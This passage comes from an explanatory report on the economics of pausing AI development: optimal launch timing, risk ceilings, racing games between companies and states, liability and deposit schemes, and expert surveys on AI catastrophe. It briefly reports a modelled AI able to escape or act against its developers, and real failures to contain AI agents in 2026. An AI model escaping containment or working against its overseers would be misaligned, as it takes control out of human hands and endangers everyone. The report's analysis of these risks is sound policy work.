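Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the yearly chance with it (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would remove 2 percentage points of risk, but during that year about 2 percent of people who would have survived the launch would die.

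The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
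| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk starts high and safety research makes moderate progress. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

The formula overstates the harm of a short delay, though. It gives everybody a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, or about 200 million deaths a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. The real rate is lower because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the real death rate, the threshold at 10 percent progress falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and people facing a 20 percent risk should wait roughly ten years instead of eight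 months. As a rule of thumb, a year's delay saves lives among people alive today if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. Bostrom cites an earlier model in which the only goal is that humanity survives. The only downside of waiting is then the yearly risk, b, that something other than AI causes extinction. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to b/(b + r), where r is the yearly rate of progress in reducing that risk. With b at 0.1 percent and r at 10 percent, that is about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, reaching that level takes 29 years, and at today's death rate about 1.8 billion people would die in the meantime. Further evidence about AI could not settle the choice between waiting eight months and waiting 29 years, because that choice depends on how much the survival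 of humanity matters beyond the lives of the people in it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

### If wealth is all that people wait for

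Houlden extends the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* so that the planner can make AI safer by waiting. The extended model assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and brings a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, which a six-month pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause did more harm than good. It helped only when people's utility rose almost logarithmically with consumption and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.3 percent in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4 percent in some others.

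Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with each year of pause reducing the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent, a five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In the original results, no pause was again best for more risk-averse planners. In August 2025, however, Houlden reported that an error in the code had made it settle on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, some pause is best in more cases.

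The correction changes the conclusion considerably. With a risk aversion coefficient (γ) of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause in the same model is about 14 years. The planner then runs the AI for six years instead of two and a half, yet accepts a lower total risk of extinction, about 1.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent. Waiting raises welfare by only about 1 percent, but it is still the better choice because a cautious planner gains little from extra wealth and so loses little by getting it later.

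This planner cares only about consumption. If AI also saved lives, the loss from waiting would be much larger, as it is for Bostrom. The argument that delay causes large losses therefore depends mostly on medicine and much less on economic growth.

### Early or late?

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing briefly before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready in five years. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 5 percent a year until then, 70 percent a year for the first few months afterwards, and 25 percent a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months, and if it starts at 50 percent, about 16 months. If people could also shorten the first five years, the best plan would be to finish the system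 as soon as possible and then pause, unless the initial risk were very high.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues for pausing early. The paper measures the danger as a monthly hazard rate. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, which converts into a probability as follows:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. State hazard comes from operating the current model, and step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger one.

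During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. If the company afterwards follows the same path it would have taken anyway, another month of safety work is worth having when:

share of later hazard removed per month × hazard still ahead > state hazard now

In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed. At the start, a month of research at the company's usual level removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard of 1.386, or about 0.11, while the state hazard of the first model adds only 0.002. A month's delay is therefore well worth taking. The value of a delay falls as models become more dangerous and less of the path remains, and it turns negative just before month 16. At the end, standing still for one month would carry a risk of more than 40 percent.

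Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to study an unreleased system. In most of Bostrom's models, AI harms nobody before its launch, so the only harm from a late pause is that people go without AI's benefits in the meantime. When he instead assumes that nearly finished systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate, the best pause is often shorter. In Gan's scenario, the current model can already escape or act against its developers. In 2026, developers disclosed failures to contain AI agents. These failures give some support to Gan's assumption, but they do not establish hazards anywhere near as severe as those in the scenario.

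Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. If the research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early loses its value on later models, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent, so the date matters much less than whether the pause happens.

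### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed several ways to pace American AI companies. A government could temporarily pause model improvements, require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research, or make them do AI research with models that are months old. It could also cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

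Gan asks whether a regulator could promise such a ceiling and also promise that no stage of development would arrive more than a year late. The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

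The scenario caps the hazard at about 0.049 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay, but it also has to develop the models in that time.

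Gan's solution is to do the safety research first. For a year, all computing power goes to safety. Computing power quadruples in the meantime, so the company can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Whether this works depends on how productive that research is:

| Productivity, compared with the scenario's estimate | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year value to customers |
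|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No policy can do it | | |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months first | 8% | 4.1% |

Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent would be well worth losing 13 percent of the value of five years' services. But the loss is more severe than it sounds, because customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company with investors and paying users would find that very hard to survive without government support.

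The larger weakness is that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The scenario's estimate was worked out backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that a regime of strict outside assessment would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause, so the research had to remove 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month, or about 64 percent a year. If the true figure were 10 percent a year, one of the rates that Bostrom considers, safety research would be about a tenth as productive as the scenario assumes, and neither of the two promises would come close to being met. Both would also fail if much of what researchers learned from today's models did not apply to stronger ones.

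Lower estimates of the danger do not remove this difficulty. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and finds the same limits on productivity, because the ceiling in those versions falls with the risk. If the ceiling stayed fixed, a lower risk would make both promises easier to keep.

When research is less productive than expected, a ceiling makes the delay longer, while a rule about computing power keeps the delay fixed and lets the risk vary. To stay close to a ceiling, companies would have to wait 25 months if research were half as productive as estimated, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, requiring companies to reserve shares of computing power for safety and customers would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and the rule about older research models would raise it by about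 17, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous systems.

A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk than it may seem to. A company could stay at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months and reach a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The table shows 8 percent because the research keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. A cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total risk directly.

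### How pauses can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would matter more. Development may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempt on national security grounds. A temporary halt may turn into a permanent ban, since the people in charge can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

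Another worry is that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive afterwards. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that this would make things worse, because a company that resumes with more computing power spends less time with each dangerous model. In the model, even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, whereas a pause after about month 13 would raise it. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid catch-up makes each step riskier, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think possible, the benefit could disappear.

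Anthropic provides the first practical case of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

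By Bostrom's reckoning, a small reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay that short. Even if AI were about to end all deaths at once, about 425,000 people would die in two and a half days, and cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 20,000 would save as many. The benefit may be larger than two or three days suggest, because researchers who spend six weeks on safety learn six weeks' worth even if capabilities arrive almost on time. Still, in September Amodei had argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two, which is far more than one company's six weeks.

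A rival could catch up during a delay of a year or more. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to close the gap if the leader stopped. Bostrom finds a leader's voluntary pause relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months.

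This objection is strong only if the rival would be more reckless with the technology or would use it for worse purposes. If the rival were equally careful, losing the lead would be bad for the company or country that lost it but might make little difference to the risk for everyone else. Sharing safety research helps in either case, because a rival that catches up can then use what the leader learned. The AI Futures Project's proposal to count only published safety research towards the required share would encourage sharing.

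A developer can use its lead only once. If Gan is right that early months are worth the most, the leader should use it now. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest from the finished system, a leader that pauses now may have no lead left when a pause would help most. Whether rivals would respond to a pause by slowing down or speeding up is a question for models of racing.

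## Why might companies and states take risks that society would refuse?

A company that slows down alone loses income from the delay, while most of the added safety goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. This imbalance can lead a company or a government to accept a gamble that the public would refuse, even if everyone agrees on the odds.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $50 billion and give its customers benefits worth another $30 billion, but would carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $100 billion, so society should refuse. The company, however, cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy is an expected loss of $5 billion, a tenth of what it would earn. That expected loss would be the same if the disaster killed a billion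 people. A start-up worth $5 billion would expect to lose only $50 million, so companies that are worth less have more reason to take the risk.

The company's owners would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful. But at the official value of a life, a 1 percent chance of death counts as a $100,000 loss. Even an owner who valued their own life a hundred times more highly would put the loss at $10 million, and a successful founder can expect to make far more than that.

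In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on their own survival. Future people have the most at stake but cannot pay anyone to protect them. Countries can leave one another to pay for safety, because a measure that prevents extinction protects them all. Companies keep the profits from a more capable model, while much of the benefit of their safety research goes to rivals. Governments have no long record of such disasters and may underestimate the danger, though they could also overestimate it. Finally, ministers can show voters a good response to a disaster but not a disaster they prevented.

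The second reason is that each country gets only a small share of the benefit of reducing a global risk. If every life counts equally, a measure that saves $100 worth of lives worldwide saves about $4 worth of American lives and 30 cents' worth of Australian lives.

### A race between two players

Rivalry can lead companies and states to take risks that none of them wants. Suppose two companies, or two countries, each decide whether to race to build an advanced AI or hold back. If either deploys one, there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 1,000, so each side's expected loss is 50. The winner gains 30 and the loser loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 10 from the race itself but lose 50 from the risk of disaster, a net loss of 40.

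| Your choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −60 | 0 |
| Race for a prize of 30 | −40 | −20 |
| Race for a prize of 60 | −25 | +10 |

With a prize of 30, each player does best by matching its rival. If the rival races, the player faces the danger anyway and may as well try to win. If the rival holds back, racing would create a danger for a prize too small to justify it. Both players racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and the second is better for both. A player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so trust or good monitoring may be enough to prevent a race.

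With a prize of 60, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get −25 when both could have had 0 by holding back. Each player would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so restraint needs enforcement, such as a penalty of more than 10 for racing.

Restraint can hold without a penalty only if the expected loss is larger than the prize. For a prize of 60, the chance of disaster would have to be above 6 percent, and for a prize of 30, above 3 percent. A single player who believed the chance was only 1 percent would therefore race even against a rival who held back, and the rival would then have to race too. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where all players end up equally reckless, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of recklessness can last.

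AI company leaders have talked as if they were playing for the smaller prize. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international treaty on safety "fanciful". The post itself disputes the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

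### Why a bigger disaster might not slow the race

If the rival is going to race, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice in the table. Racing for a prize of 30 beats holding back by 20. If the disaster caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the payoffs would be −490 for racing and −510 for holding back, which still differ by 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) bases its model on this cancellation of the shared loss. The first player to deploy incurs a cost and wins the prize if the system is safe, while the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer.

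Suppose the system is 95 percent likely to be safe, a disaster costs each player 1,000, and deployment costs 19. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 20 (19 divided by 0.95). Deployment has a positive expected value for the player who deploys only if the prize is worth more than 73, and for both players together only if it is worth more than 125. If the prize is worth between 20 and 73, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster cost each player 10,000, the range would be 20 to 546.

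The result depends on Tan's assumption that somebody will deploy. He compares being first with being second and includes no outcome in which both players hold back. When that outcome is possible, a bigger disaster does encourage restraint. In the two-player example, racing for a prize of 60 against a rival who holds back is worth +10 if the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 and −440 if the loss is 10,000. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the RAND Corporation, found restraint to be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once one is under way. The distinction is fair, but a race that has started can still stop if each side can see what the other is doing.

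The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds no danger of its own. If two racers each brought a separate 5 percent chance of disaster, the combined chance would be 9.75 percent, and joining a race for a prize of 30 would be worth −87.5, compared with −60 for staying out. In the example, a second player should stay out if its entry would add more than 2 percentage points to the risk. A second racer may add little risk if the danger comes only from the first system to reach some level of ability, but it may nearly double the risk if any development programme could go badly wrong on the way.

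A player who believes it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. Suppose it thinks its own system is 95 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 90 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 50. That exceeds the deployment cost of 19, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Its reason to race grows with the size of the disaster it fears. Tan reports that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified competing on roughly these grounds. Each can sincerely believe he is the safest, though they cannot all be right.

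Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up. In the two-player example, however, restraint would become possible even with a prize of 60 if the accident raised both players' estimate of the danger from 5 to 7 percent.

### When danger makes rivals stop

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

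Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 5 percent a year, and if both pace themselves, by 2.5 percent. When the yearly risk of disaster is constant, the outcomes are:

| Yearly risk while capabilities are ahead of safety | What the firms do |
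|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race |
| 2.5% to 5% | Either both race or both pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% | Pace themselves, since a leader would slow down even if its rival never did |

Greater danger makes pacing more attractive in this model, unlike in Tan's, because a leader that slows down lowers the risk. Faster safety research also makes pacing more attractive, because firms then sacrifice less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1.25 and 2.5 percent. That is a good argument for publicly funding safety research, even if companies would capture part of the benefit. But the firms in the model care only about their profits, so they would accept some risks that the public might not.

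In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing themselves. Each paces itself as long as the other does, and races for ever if the other starts racing. The threat weakens if a firm can develop a powerful model in secret, because it will have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. With the numbers above, a yearly risk of 3 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing can last only if rivals discover hidden progress within about three years. At a yearly risk of 2.6 percent, the limit is about six months. If profits and dangers moved ten times as fast, these limits would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who track the models companies use internally, as METR has begun to do.

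Better monitoring does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms can stop developing but never restart. Development itself creates the danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news takes long enough to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes.

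They then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. In their illustration, the danger is extreme, equal to a 63 percent chance of disaster a year if one unit of time is a year. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is reasonable. The effect of monitoring is then surprising:

- If news of a stop takes three years on average, reasonable firms can agree to stop on the same day.
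- If it takes one year, they cannot. Each prefers to keep going until it has checked that the other really stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival will find out and follow quickly.

An inspection system that is only moderately fast could therefore do more harm than a slow one when trust is low. The precise figures mean little, but the reasoning behind them suggests that an inspection regime should not make it too comfortable to wait and see what the other side does.

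### How the number of companies matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster rival companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. It uses the scenario from Gan's work on pauses, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each company decides how much computing power to put into making its models more capable.

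Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. A rule that binds everyone is worth keeping for another month if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A single company in a group of three, delaying alone, requires 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the lead adds the other 7.5. If a month's delay reduced the cumulative hazard by 5 points, that would be twenty times the reduction the three companies together need to justify it, but none of them would delay alone.

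| Arrangement in Gan's scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| One of three almost stops, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three companies race, each with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
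| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The rule in the last row maximises the three companies' joint profits and ignores the harm to everybody else. Even under this rule, the companies would almost stop, and development would take 69 months. But Gan also leaves out what customers would lose during the delay, and he sets the strength of competition so that three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that allocation, but not whether it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain.

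The safety row in the table is relevant to the audits and internal controls that AI executives agreed to at the White House in September 2026. Their accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model each company has as much reason to hurry as before. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from a twentieth to a quarter, the companies would offset some of the benefit by moving more computing power from customers to research.

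Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, companies divide resources between speed and safety, and each shifts resources towards speed as more companies join the race. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the case in the left-hand column of the two-player table.

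In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and any further ones make the race less reckless. Adding players to the two-player example suggests one possible reason. When everybody races, the advantage of joining in is 20 with two players, 13 with three and 10 with four, because each newcomer has a smaller chance of winning. If every extra racer adds danger of its own, the smaller advantage may not justify joining. In Gan's model, when each company brings a fixed amount of hazard, companies may likewise put less into research as others enter. In the cases he calculates, the total risk still rises because there are more companies. Fewer companies are therefore safer in two of these three models, but the result depends on how much danger each newcomer adds.

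A merger would be a drastic way to slow AI development by ending the race between companies. In Gan's model, the merged company would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But Leigh warns that a company or government with machine intelligence far beyond everyone else's might escape competition, diplomacy and political correction altogether. A common rule would keep several companies in the market, though rivals who agree to limit research may face antitrust problems. Gan notes that American guidance judges certain joint ventures and safety standards case by case, unlike agreements to fix prices.

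Limits on computing power or other resources can raise or lower risk, depending on how many companies are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of companies. With few competitors, a company with more resources can pursue both speed and safety, so taking resources away may make it less careful. With many, extra resources mostly intensify the race. A tax on chips would therefore be a poor substitute for a rule about how companies use them, at least while only a handful of companies are near the frontier.

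They also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first, because private competitors would respond by becoming more cautious. Presumably this would only work if the project had a realistic chance of success. If the government lost patience and ordered the project to hurry, it would add another competitor to the race.

### Will rivals follow a company that slows down?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. This would also explain why companies spending billions on the race ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to cut corners.

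In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one company's small slowdown depends on the number of companies and on how large the winner's prize is compared with the value every surviving company keeps. With two companies, the rival always slows down a little too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. A large slowdown has a clearer effect. In the table, when one of three companies almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, but the industry achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Amodei's promised six-week delay is far smaller than this, so the model gives little reason to expect much of a response.

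Gan also considers a remedy that needs no limit on research. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its own research created. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A company that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and published discoveries would reach foreign rivals, who might not publish their own. Gan's model covers only the danger of losing control, so it ignores people who might use published methods to cause harm deliberately.

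### Making the risk-taker pay

Economists usually recommend charging for an externality. In the two-player race for a prize of 60, a charge of more than 10 on anyone who deploys would mean that neither player gains by deploying if the other holds back. A charge of more than 35 would make holding back the better choice even if the other player deploys. Each deployment does an expected harm of 50 to the other player, so a charge equal to that harm would exceed both thresholds.

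A tax on expected harm would also deter the company in the first example, which could earn $50 billion by imposing an expected loss of $100 billion. The company would owe the tax before any disaster, so it could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. But the government would have to know the probability of disaster. If officials thought the risk was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would charge $10 billion, and the company would go ahead.

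Liability avoids that problem because courts act after the harm has happened and don't need to estimate its probability. But a company worth $500 billion could pay only 5 percent of the damages for a million deaths. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that neither official approval nor mandatory testing is enough alone. When tests are cheap, however, combining them with liability comes close to the best outcome for society, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm they do. The combination makes sense for frequent, moderate harms, but only testing can help against extinction.

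Tan proposes collecting the money in advance. A company would deposit capital with an independent custodian before deploying an AI, and would lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He calculates that the deposit should be twice the loss that a disaster would cause each player, or 2,000 in the example with a loss of 1,000, because the company discounts its own loss and ignores its rival's. Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but says that a smaller deposit would still help.

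The deposit could be much smaller than he says. His formula assumes that the company loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe, a 5 percent chance. But under the rule he describes, a company that skipped the certificate would certainly lose the deposit, so 100 would deter it as well as a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000. For the worst risks, companies could not pay even this smaller deposit. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the United States is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the figure would be $34 billion, which the largest companies could pay. The scheme also depends entirely on the quality of the certificate, since a company that obtained one for a dangerous system would get its money back.

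Between countries there is nobody to collect a tax or hold a deposit, so the penalty for racing has to come from the other side, for instance through the threat to race in return that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Countries could also make winning less valuable. If the winner of the race for 60 had to hand more than 10 of it to the loser, neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. Tan discusses a "windfall clause", in which the winner promises beforehand to share its gains. In the example where deployment costs 19, the loser would have to receive 42 percent of the prize to bring the race into line with the players' joint interest. But Tan also assumes that the first to build such an AI would dominate its rival in every field, and a country that powerful could break its promise.

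## What probabilities do experts and markets give?

Setting a tax on expected harm requires an estimate of the probability of disaster, as did the cutoffs and budgets in the earlier models. Because there are no past cases to count, researchers have mostly asked people to estimate it, and a few have tried to infer it from bond prices.

### The 5 percent figure

The estimate Jones cites comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, offered payment, and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about extinction.

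| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The medians are inconsistent. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave a median probability twice as high. The groups were random samples, so the difference probably comes from the wording, because the narrower question describes a mechanism, which makes the outcome easier to imagine.

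Critics also question whether the respondents are representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk view. Grace replies that the median is still 5 percent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to be taking part to promote a cause. But this also means that the survey result includes many first guesses, some from people who could not remember considering the subject before.

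It is also unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction. Grace notes that some respondents wrote about other disasters, and thinks the share who had literal extinction in mind may be low. The survey is old for this field. She repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its experts are more varied than Grace's. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered one round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff.

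In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe. It defined one as the death, within five years, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The experts answered for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe:

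| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the risk fivefold over the longer periods and about twelvefold by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this was because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Some panelists doubted that deaths would reach 10 percent of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

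The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15 percent by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent.

The fivefold difference does not measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because the question compared two different worlds rather than the effects of a policy. If progress turns out to be rapid, that may be because powerful AI is easy to build, and it would still be easy to build after a government imposed a delay. Slowing down in such a world could improve safety by much less than the gap between the rows.

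Combining the rows into a single forecast requires a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually judge that the rapid scenario had come true. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the difference, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. If rapid progress has a 25 percent chance and slow progress has the remaining 75 percent, the combined risk by 2100 is about 4 percent. If rapid progress has a 90 percent chance and slow progress the remaining 10 percent, the risk is about 9 percent.

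### When a million deaths counts as a catastrophe

In the study that assigned responsibility for AI's risks to developers and governments, 272 experts gave much higher probabilities. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, read one another's anonymous reasons and then answer again. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, up to catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions.

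| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

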